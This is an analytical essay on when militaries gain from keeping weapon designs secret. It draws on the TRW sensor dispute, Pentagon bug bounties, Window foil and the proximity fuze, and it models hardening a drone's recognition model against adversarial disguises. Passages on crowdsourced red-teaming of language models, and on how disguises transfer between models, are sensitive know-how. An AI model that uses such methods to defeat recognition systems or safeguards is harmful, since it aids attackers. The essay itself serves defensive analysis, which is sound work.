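In June 1997 the Pentagon flew an infrared sensor past a mock warhead and a group of decoys in space. Boeing built the sensor, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software that was supposed to pick out the warhead. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had dismissed the year before, had already accused the company of misrepresenting what its software could do. In 2000 Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, studied documents from her lawsuit and argued that the sensor could not tell warheads from decoys, because both flickered unpredictably. He sent his argument to the White House in a letter, which the Pentagon then classified.

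TRW maintained that its software had correctly identified the warhead when engineers ran it on the flight data afterwards. The General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for Congress, published two reviews in 2002. It found that the contractors had reported the test's main results and limitations in writing between August 1997 and April 1998. The sensor had often detected targets where there were none. The claim of success rested on about a third of the target signals the sensor had collected, and TRW had cut down the software's reference data to match that third. The auditors also criticised the contractors for calling the sensor's performance "excellent".

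A team of scientists from federally funded laboratories had reviewed the software for the Pentagon in 1998 and judged it well designed, needing only some refinement. But the team had not processed the raw flight data itself, so the auditors concluded that the review had neither proved nor disproved TRW's claim.

Classification did not hide the sensor's problems from the programme office, which had the contractors' reports, but it made the dispute much harder to settle. Schwartz's lawsuit ended after the government invoked state secrets. MIT, which runs one of the laboratories that took part in the 1998 review, said in 2004 that it could not investigate Postol's complaint about the review without access to classified material. The Pentagon chose a rival company's interceptor in 1998, so TRW's software never went into service. But the rival's interceptor also had to pick out a warhead among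 realistic decoys with an infrared sensor, and the public had no independent answer on whether it could.

The patrol drone's makers could make the same kind of claim. If they tested the model on the third of the footage in which trucks were clearest, a reviewer who received only their processed results could confirm the arithmetic, but he would need the raw video to see how they had chosen the footage.

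### Seven hackers and an F-15

In August 2019 the US Air Force gave seven vetted hackers physical access to a data system from the F-15 fighter at a security conference in Las Vegas. The system, the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, collects information from the jet's cameras and sensors in flight. The Washington Post reported that after two days the hackers had found flaws that could have shut it down completely. The Air Force had tried and failed to fix some of these flaws after the same group tested the system without physical access in November 2018.

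Physical access helped the hackers a great deal, as it helps an enemy who has recovered a wreck. But they tested one component on a table, and did not show that an enemy could reach it in a flying aircraft or that losing it would stop a mission. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, blamed decades in which weapons builders had given computer security too low a priority.

The test came out of a series of bug bounties, contests that pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The figures below come from the Department of Defense and HackerOne, the company that ran the contests. The last column shows the payments divided by the number of flaws.

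| Contest | Year | Valid flaws | Paid to hackers | Average per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon | 2016 | 138 | About $75,000 | About $540 |
| Hack the Army | 2016 | 118 | About $100,000 | About $850 |
| Hack the Air Force | 2017 | 207 | Over $130,000 | About $630 |
| Hack the Marine Corps | 2018 | Nearly 150 | Over $150,000 | About $1,000 |

More than 1,400 people registered for the first contest and about 250 submitted a report. It cost about $150,000, and Ash Carter, the defence secretary, said that an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million. The contests covered mainly public websites, which anyone in the world could already attack, so inviting hackers revealed almost nothing to enemies. The contests are good evidence that the department's own staff had missed many flaws, but weak evidence about what outsiders would find in a missile.

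The Pentagon has also used crowdsourcing to test AI. In early 2024 it offered $24,000 in prizes for finding biased answers from a language model. In a later exercise, more than 200 military clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising patients' notes and giving medical advice. In January 2025 the department reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses or bias. These figures are not comparable with those from the bounties, because a possible weakness is not a confirmed flaw. The participants were mostly future users rather than hostile experts, and neither exercise tested a model that finds trucks in video.

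### The case for classification

Website owners can often repair a flaw within days, but a weapon's owner may need much longer. Suppose a fault in a missile takes 18 months to fix across the whole stock, and the enemy has a 3 per cent chance each month of finding it on his own. He then has about a 42 per cent chance of finding it before the repair is complete. Publishing the fault raises that chance to 100 per cent. Some weaknesses cannot be repaired, such as those that come from a drone's camera or flying height.

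Anderson cites an even stronger argument by Eric Rescorla, who studied databases of software flaws. If flaws are so numerous and unrelated that fixing one hardly makes a program safer, publishing a flaw does little for users who install the fix and makes it trivially easy to attack users who haven't. Anderson calls the argument disturbing and notes that other researchers favour faster disclosure.

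Outsiders also lack operational information. The hackers in Las Vegas could not judge whether a pilot would notice a fault in time, and a professor who reads a public paper about a recognition model does not know how high the drone usually flies or what its operator checks. Outsiders may therefore report flaws that no enemy could use and overlook less interesting ones that an enemy could exploit.

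Giving more people access also makes a leak more likely. If each person had a one in a thousand chance of leaking in a given year, seven vetted hackers would add about a 0.7 per cent chance of a leak that year, while the 1,400 people who registered for the first bounty would make one about 75 per cent likely.

These are good arguments against publishing a weapon's flaws or giving its design to a crowd. They are weaker against showing the design to a few experts who try to break it, since the owner can make the same repairs from a private report without telling the enemy.

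### Between secret and public

The smallest step away from full secrecy is to give cleared outsiders the design, as the government did with Skipjack. Official tests already use cleared red teams, but the number of flaws they find in weapons is mostly secret, so outsiders can't compare their results with those of the bounties. A lack of time and independent evidence may limit such teams. The Skipjack reviewers had a few weeks and relied mainly on the NSA's account of its own work, and the missile defence reviewers did not process the raw data. A useful review of the patrol drone would give outsiders the weights, unselected video and enough time to design their own attacks.

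A force can also lend vetted hackers the equipment without the design documents, as the Air Force did with the F-15 system. This puts them in a similar position to an enemy who has recovered the equipment largely intact, and it reveals less secret information than a full review. Public evidence of what this method finds comes from a few tests at most, and an agency is more likely to announce a test that made it look open-minded than one that embarrassed it.

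Under delayed publication, a researcher tells the owner first and everyone else after a fixed period. The deadline matters because owners often do nothing without one. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a company that spent a nine-month grace period arguing internally about which department was to blame. The flaw can also leak before the planned date. Blaze sent his paper to the NSA and a few colleagues in April 1994, planning to present it in November. By May somebody had passed a copy to the New York Times.

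For weapons, the period before disclosure would have to last until the last unit received the repair, which could take years for a missile, and a government might refuse to let it end. A force could instead publish the type of failure without the details. For example, it could disclose that its model had performed badly on partly covered vehicles, but this would also give the enemy a reason to cover more of its vehicles this way.

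These arrangements help only if somebody fixes the flaws that outsiders find. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed faults in its mainframe software the eighth time customers reported them.

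## When does a secret design pay?

An owner who is slow to fix flaws may do better to hide a weak design than to wait for a stronger one. The makers of the patrol drone could field an ordinary recognition model and spend their money on guards, encryption and anti-tamper parts. Or they could harden the model, usually by training it on images altered to fool it, so that a stolen copy helps the enemy less. The better choice depends on how likely the enemy is to learn the design and how much they would gain from it.

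### The break-even chance

Let p be the chance that the enemy knows the design when it matters, such as the night his trucks use the supply road. Measure each loss as the number of percentage points by which his disguises cut the share of trucks the drone finds. An ordinary model loses Lw if he knows the design (the white-box case) and Lb if he doesn't (the black-box case). A hardened model loses Lr either way. A force that keeps the ordinary model secret can expect to lose

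p · Lw + (1 − p) · Lb

Hardening is better if Lr is smaller than this, which happens when

p > (Lr − Lb) / (Lw − Lb)

| | Lw | Lb | Lr | Hardening is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance barely hampers the enemy | 65 | 55 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Ignorance hampers him badly | 65 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 |

The first row uses the damage that RAND's best- and worst-informed attackers did, with an invented figure for the hardened model. The wrong choice there leaves a force at most 5 points worse off, so it could pick the cheaper option. In the second row, a force that relied on secrecy and lost it would be 45 points worse off than if it had hardened, and one that hardened although its design stayed secret would be 15 points worse off than if it had not.

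If Lr is below Lb, hardening is the better choice at any p, because the hardened model loses less even against an enemy who knows nothing. The formula slightly understates the benefit of hardening, since a hardened model would normally lose less to an ignorant enemy than to an informed one.

### Whether disguises transfer

Lb mostly measures how well a disguise developed against the enemy's surrogate model works on the real one. Suppose that against an enemy who knows the design, a hardened model loses 40 points and an ordinary one loses 65.

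| Damage that survives transfer | Lb | Hardening is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 55 | 0 (always better) |
| 50% | 32.5 | 0.23 |
| 8% | 5 | 0.58 |

The same two models lead to opposite conclusions about secrecy, depending on the enemy's surrogate. Secrecy is nearly worthless if attacks transfer as well as they did in RAND's small experiment, where about 85 per cent of the damage survived, but valuable if they transfer as they did in the TNO tests, where a pattern made for the wrong sensor sometimes did almost nothing. An enemy who trains on footage from the right kind of camera probably falls between the two.

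A force can estimate its own figures by having one red team design disguises using the model's weights and another using only public parts, then testing both sets on the real model. If the second team lacks time or skill, the estimate of Lb will be too low and secrecy will look more useful than it is.

### What robust training costs

Robust training usually makes a model worse at labelling ordinary images, and the formula so far ignores trucks without a disguise. Let q be the share of trucks that are disguised and c the number of points the hardened model loses on the others. Hardening is then better when

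p > (Lr − Lb + c · (1 − q) / q) / (Lw − Lb)

The table applies this to the two original cases, with a cost of 5 points on undisguised trucks.

| Share of trucks disguised | Threshold with losses of 65, 55 and 60 | Threshold with losses of 65, 5 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Half | 1 (never better) | 0.33 |
| A quarter | Never better | 0.5 |
| A tenth | Never better | 1 (never better) |

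Even a modest loss of ordinary accuracy therefore rules out hardening when disguises are rare or when the hardened model is only slightly tougher. Raff and colleagues judged that most robust models give up far more than one point. The loss also depends on the pictures and generally grows with ε, the size of the changes the model has to withstand. The makers would have to measure c on their own footage, because results from tiny public photographs may not carry over to trucks filmed from the air.

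The share q is harder to estimate because the enemy chooses it. If he learns that his patterns no longer work, he may stop using them, and the force will see a model that gives up performance to protect against an attack nobody makes. Replacing it with an ordinary model could lead him to use the patterns again.

### Foil strips over Hamburg

Besides hiding designs, governments have sometimes refused to use a weapon so that the enemy could not learn from it. In 1937 Winston Churchill, prompted by the physicist Frederick Lindemann, suggested to a British committee that aircraft could scatter strips of tinfoil, cut to a special length, that would look like bombers on enemy radar. In his memoirs, reproduced in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Churchill recalls that the experts were doubtful and that secret trials began only in early 1942.

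By early 1943 tests had convinced Bomber Command, which ran Britain's bombing campaign, that the strips would work. According to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, the government still held back the strips, codenamed Window, because it feared Germany would use them against British radar. It permitted their use in July. The loss rates below are calculated from figures in ibiblio's *POINTBLANK and Area Attacks*, a chapter of a history of the Royal Air Force.

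| Operation | Bombers sent | Bombers lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All raids in 1942 | – | – | 4.1% |
| Hamburg, 24–25 July 1943, first use of Window | 791 | 12 | 1.5% |
| Essen, 25–26 July 1943 | 705 | 26 | 3.7% |
| All four British night raids on Hamburg, July–August 1943 | 3,095 | 87 | 2.8% |

At the 1942 loss rate, the British would have lost about 32 bombers on the first Hamburg raid, so Window may have saved about 20 aircraft and their crews that night. German searchlights waved aimlessly, and a British listener heard a German controller complain that he could not follow any of the bombers. The gain was much smaller the next night at Essen, although the two cities' defences may have differed. Thirty of the 87 bombers lost over Hamburg went down on the last raid, which the crews flew through thunderstorms.

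If the difference between the 1942 loss rate and the Hamburg average was typical, the British lost about 13 more aircraft for every thousand bombers they sent without Window during the months of waiting. Nobody can estimate the British losses that waiting prevented, because they depend on what German bombers would have done with the strips. Germany adapted by sending single-seat fighters to hunt by searchlight without radar guidance, and by adding equipment to its radars to help them detect aircraft through the foil.

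### Shells that could not fall on land

The proximity fuze was a small radio that set off a shell as it passed close to a target, so anti-aircraft gunners no longer needed a direct hit or exact timing. American air commanders, including General Henry Arnold, worried that Germany would copy it and use it against their planes. According to Allen, a writer for the Warfare History Network, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed British and American strategy, banned its use anywhere the enemy could recover one and work out its design. An enemy can recover and study a shell that fails to explode, just as it can a crashed drone.

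An unsigned aviation forum post, *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*, is a weak source but describes how gunners could obey such a rule. In 1944, British guns along the coast used the fuzes against V-1 flying bombs, so the duds fell into the sea. The post also mentions land artillery using them in the South Pacific that year. Allied artillery in Europe first used them in the Battle of the Bulge, which began in December 1944.

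NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the requirement for a land artillery version to late 1942, about two years earlier. Engineers spent part of those two years developing it, so the ban does not account for the whole delay. While the ban held back finished fuzes, Allied infantry fought without them, but in return Allied bomber crews did not face German guns with the same fuze. General Earle Partridge, who commanded an American bomber division in Europe, said in 1969 that facing such guns had been his main fear.

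In February 1945, American intelligence estimated that Germany would need at least six months to copy the fuze, according to Flight Journal. The magazine also reports that Germany may have obtained an American fuze during the Battle of the Bulge. Six months from December 1944 would have been June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered.

The fuze's release was therefore timed almost perfectly, at least in hindsight. Suppose a new weapon gains its owner g each month, and the enemy's copy, which appears d months after first use, costs him h each month. If he starts using the weapon T months before the war ends, his total gain is

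g · T − h · (T − d) if T is longer than d, and g · T otherwise

If the enemy's copy will hurt the owner less than the original helps him, he should start using the weapon at once. If the copy will hurt him more, he should start exactly d months before the war ends, where d is the time the enemy needs to copy it. Suppose d is six months and the copy's monthly harm, h, is twice the original's monthly gain, g. Starting six months before the end then gains 6g, while starting a year before gains nothing overall. But no commander knows when a war will end, and the enemy may invent the same weapon in the meantime, in which case the owner gains nothing by waiting.

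### Modes held back for war

A war reserve mode applies the same idea to part of a system. A radar might use some frequencies every day and save others for war, so that an enemy who has recorded its signals for years will at first jam the wrong frequencies.

The calculation differs from that for Window or the fuze because the enemy learns nothing he can use himself, and his knowledge only ends the advantage. If he needs d months to understand the mode, its owner gets about d months of benefit no matter when the owner starts using it, and should save it for the months that matter most. A force could likewise keep a second recognition model for its drones and load it on the eve of an offensive. In the second of the original cases, the new model would improve detection by up to 60 points on each night of truck hunting before the enemy knew it.

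The reserve model would have to differ greatly from the everyday one, and it would not have been used against real disguises. Operators would have to fly it to get used to its mistakes, and every flight near the front risks leaving a wreck for the enemy to study.

Secrecy can also stop a military from using its own weapons. Breaking Defense (2015) reported complaints that some cyber and electronic means of missile defence were too secret to use. One proposed remedy was a single missile-defence command that could combine classified and unclassified means. A commander who doesn't know about a secret mode cannot plan to use it, and may buy or request something else to fill the gap.

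### What hiding missile defences is worth

Few researchers have tried to quantify the value of secrecy. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) did so in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, using a planning program for the US military. The program places ships and land batteries to limit the damage from an attacker who can see them and aims at whatever they cover worst. The researchers then reran the program with parts of the defence hidden from the attacker.

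Their example is an imaginary North Korean attack on 12 cities and bases in South Korea and Japan. Each target is worth about 7 to 10 points, for a total of 103. Each faces at most one missile in the lighter attack and up to ten in the heavier one.

| What the attacker sees | Expected damage, lighter attack | Expected damage, heavier attack |
|---|---|---|
| There is no defence | 103.0 | 829.9 |
| Everything, including which interceptors will meet which missile | 22.7 | 456.1 |
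| The defenders' positions, but not the plan for using the interceptors | 1.0 | 394.4 |
| Only the land batteries | – | 355.5 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 152.2 |

Against the lighter attack, the defenders only need to hide their plan for using the interceptors, and hiding the ships and batteries too gains nothing more. The plan resembles Kerckhoffs's replaceable key, because commanders can change it until the missiles are in the air. Similarly, the drone's crew could change flight times from day to day even if the enemy had the drone's weights.

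Against the heavier attack, complete secrecy is worth 303.9 points, the difference between the second row and the last. Two-thirds of that comes from hiding the land batteries as well as everything else. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that an attacker who sees nothing believes there is no defence and aims accordingly. A real enemy would expect some interceptors and might send extra missiles. Brown and colleagues also call their target values arbitrary.

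Hiding only the ships reduces the damage by 38.9 points, about the same as the 38.2 that the destroyer contributes when the enemy can see everyone's position. If the enemy has an even chance of finding the ships anyway, hiding them is worth only about 19 points, and the destroyer is the better purchase if the two cost the same. If the attacker secretly moves his own missiles between launch sites, hiding the ships doesn't reduce the damage, which stays at about 394.

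Brown and colleagues also give a small example in which a defender has two targets and two perfect interceptors, and faces two perfect missiles. If the attacker sees where the interceptors are, he always destroys one target. Suppose instead that the defender secretly chooses at random whether to assign both interceptors to the first target, both to the second, or one to each. The attacker then destroys nothing if he happens to divide his missiles the same way, so the defender has a one-in-three chance of losing nothing. The defender has to hide only the result of the random choice, because knowing the method doesn't help the attacker.

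Their main calculation still assumes that the attacker sees everything. They point out that if he knows less or can do less, the defender does no worse than planned, much as Shannon argued.

### Secrecy without numbers

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, argues that security researchers overestimate attackers by treating them as all-powerful programmers who will find any attack that exists. He proposes measuring how hard it is to derive an attack from a full description of the system, based on the running time of the shortest program that turns the system's code into the attack's code. A system is then secure if the derivation is very long, even when the attacker can read all the code.

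Pavlovic suggests that an attacker who knows a system's design may still struggle to find an attack, but gives no measurements. The idea does not help much with a recognition model, because anyone with the weights can attack it with the same gradient procedure that works on other networks. An unusual defence makes finding an attack harder, though Tramèr and colleagues still broke such defences.

His other suggestion is more useful here. In a toy game, an attacker and a defender with equal forces push at each other's borders. A defender who only restores his border where it has been pushed in loses, because the attacker sees where the defender is weakest. A defender who gives up a little ground to lure the attacker in can observe his methods and eventually contain him. For the drone, this would mean letting some disguised trucks through while analysts study them and retrain the model. However,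 the commander beside the road might not take the bait every time, as the attacker in the game does.

Pavlovic also accepts that hidden designs stop protecting a system over time. His example is DVD encryption. Every disc had to carry the key to be playable, so the protection lasted only until someone worked out where to look. An attack drone that carries its own decryption key has the same weakness.

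Park and Park (2026) argue formally against secrecy in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, friendly and hostile hackers choose which system to examine, and whoever finds a flaw first either reports it or exploits it. A closed system takes more effort to examine, so it attracts mainly hackers who expect a large reward. These are more often hostile, because hostile hackers tend to gain more from a flaw. Park and Park prove that when there are enough hackers, a hostile hacker is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

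If this holds for weapons, secrecy leaves more faults unrepaired, and Lw is larger than it would be for an open design. But the proof depends on many people examining the system. If an average of five people examine it, the chance that nobody does is under 1 per cent, but this rises to about 61 per cent if the average is half a person. Few friendly outsiders could study a drone's weights even if a ministry published them, because they lack the ministry's footage and aircraft. The model also leaves out the owner's testers.

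### Service life, updates and identical copies

The value of p rises over a system's life. At a leak rate of 5 per cent a year, p passes 0.25 in the sixth year and 0.5 in the fourteenth. A missile in service for twenty years therefore starts below both thresholds in the original table and ends above them. If war is equally likely at any time in those twenty years, the average p is about 0.37, which favours hardening in the second case but not the first.

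Crashes raise p much faster than spies do. Suppose one lost drone in a hundred gives the enemy a readable model, and every drone carries the same one. After 29 losses p passes 0.25, and after 69 it passes 0.5. A force that loses ten drones a day would reach the second figure in a week. The owner can lower p again by replacing the model. If the enemy gets a copy at once and needs C months to exploit it, and the owner replaces the model every R months, the enemy has a working disguise for the current version for this share of the time:

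(R − C) / R, or zero if R is shorter than C

If C is four months, the low end of the Ukrainian researchers' estimate for countermeasures in general, a model replaced once a year is exposed for two-thirds of its life. To keep p below 0.5, the owner has to replace the model more often than every eight months, and to keep it below 0.25, about every five months. Faster updates don't change Lb. If the disguise for the old version also works on the new one, the formula understates the fleet's exposure.

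Identical software also makes drones fail together. If a disguise has an even chance of fooling a given model, a disguised truck that passes three drones with the same model escapes all of them about half the time. If the three carried different models whose mistakes were unrelated, it would escape them all about one time in eight. Spreading four versions evenly across the fleet would also quadruple the number of drones that must be lost before the enemy probably has a copy of any particular version.

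The makers would then have to train, test and update four models. Those models would probably be weaker if each learned from only a quarter of the pictures, and more alike if each learned from all of them.
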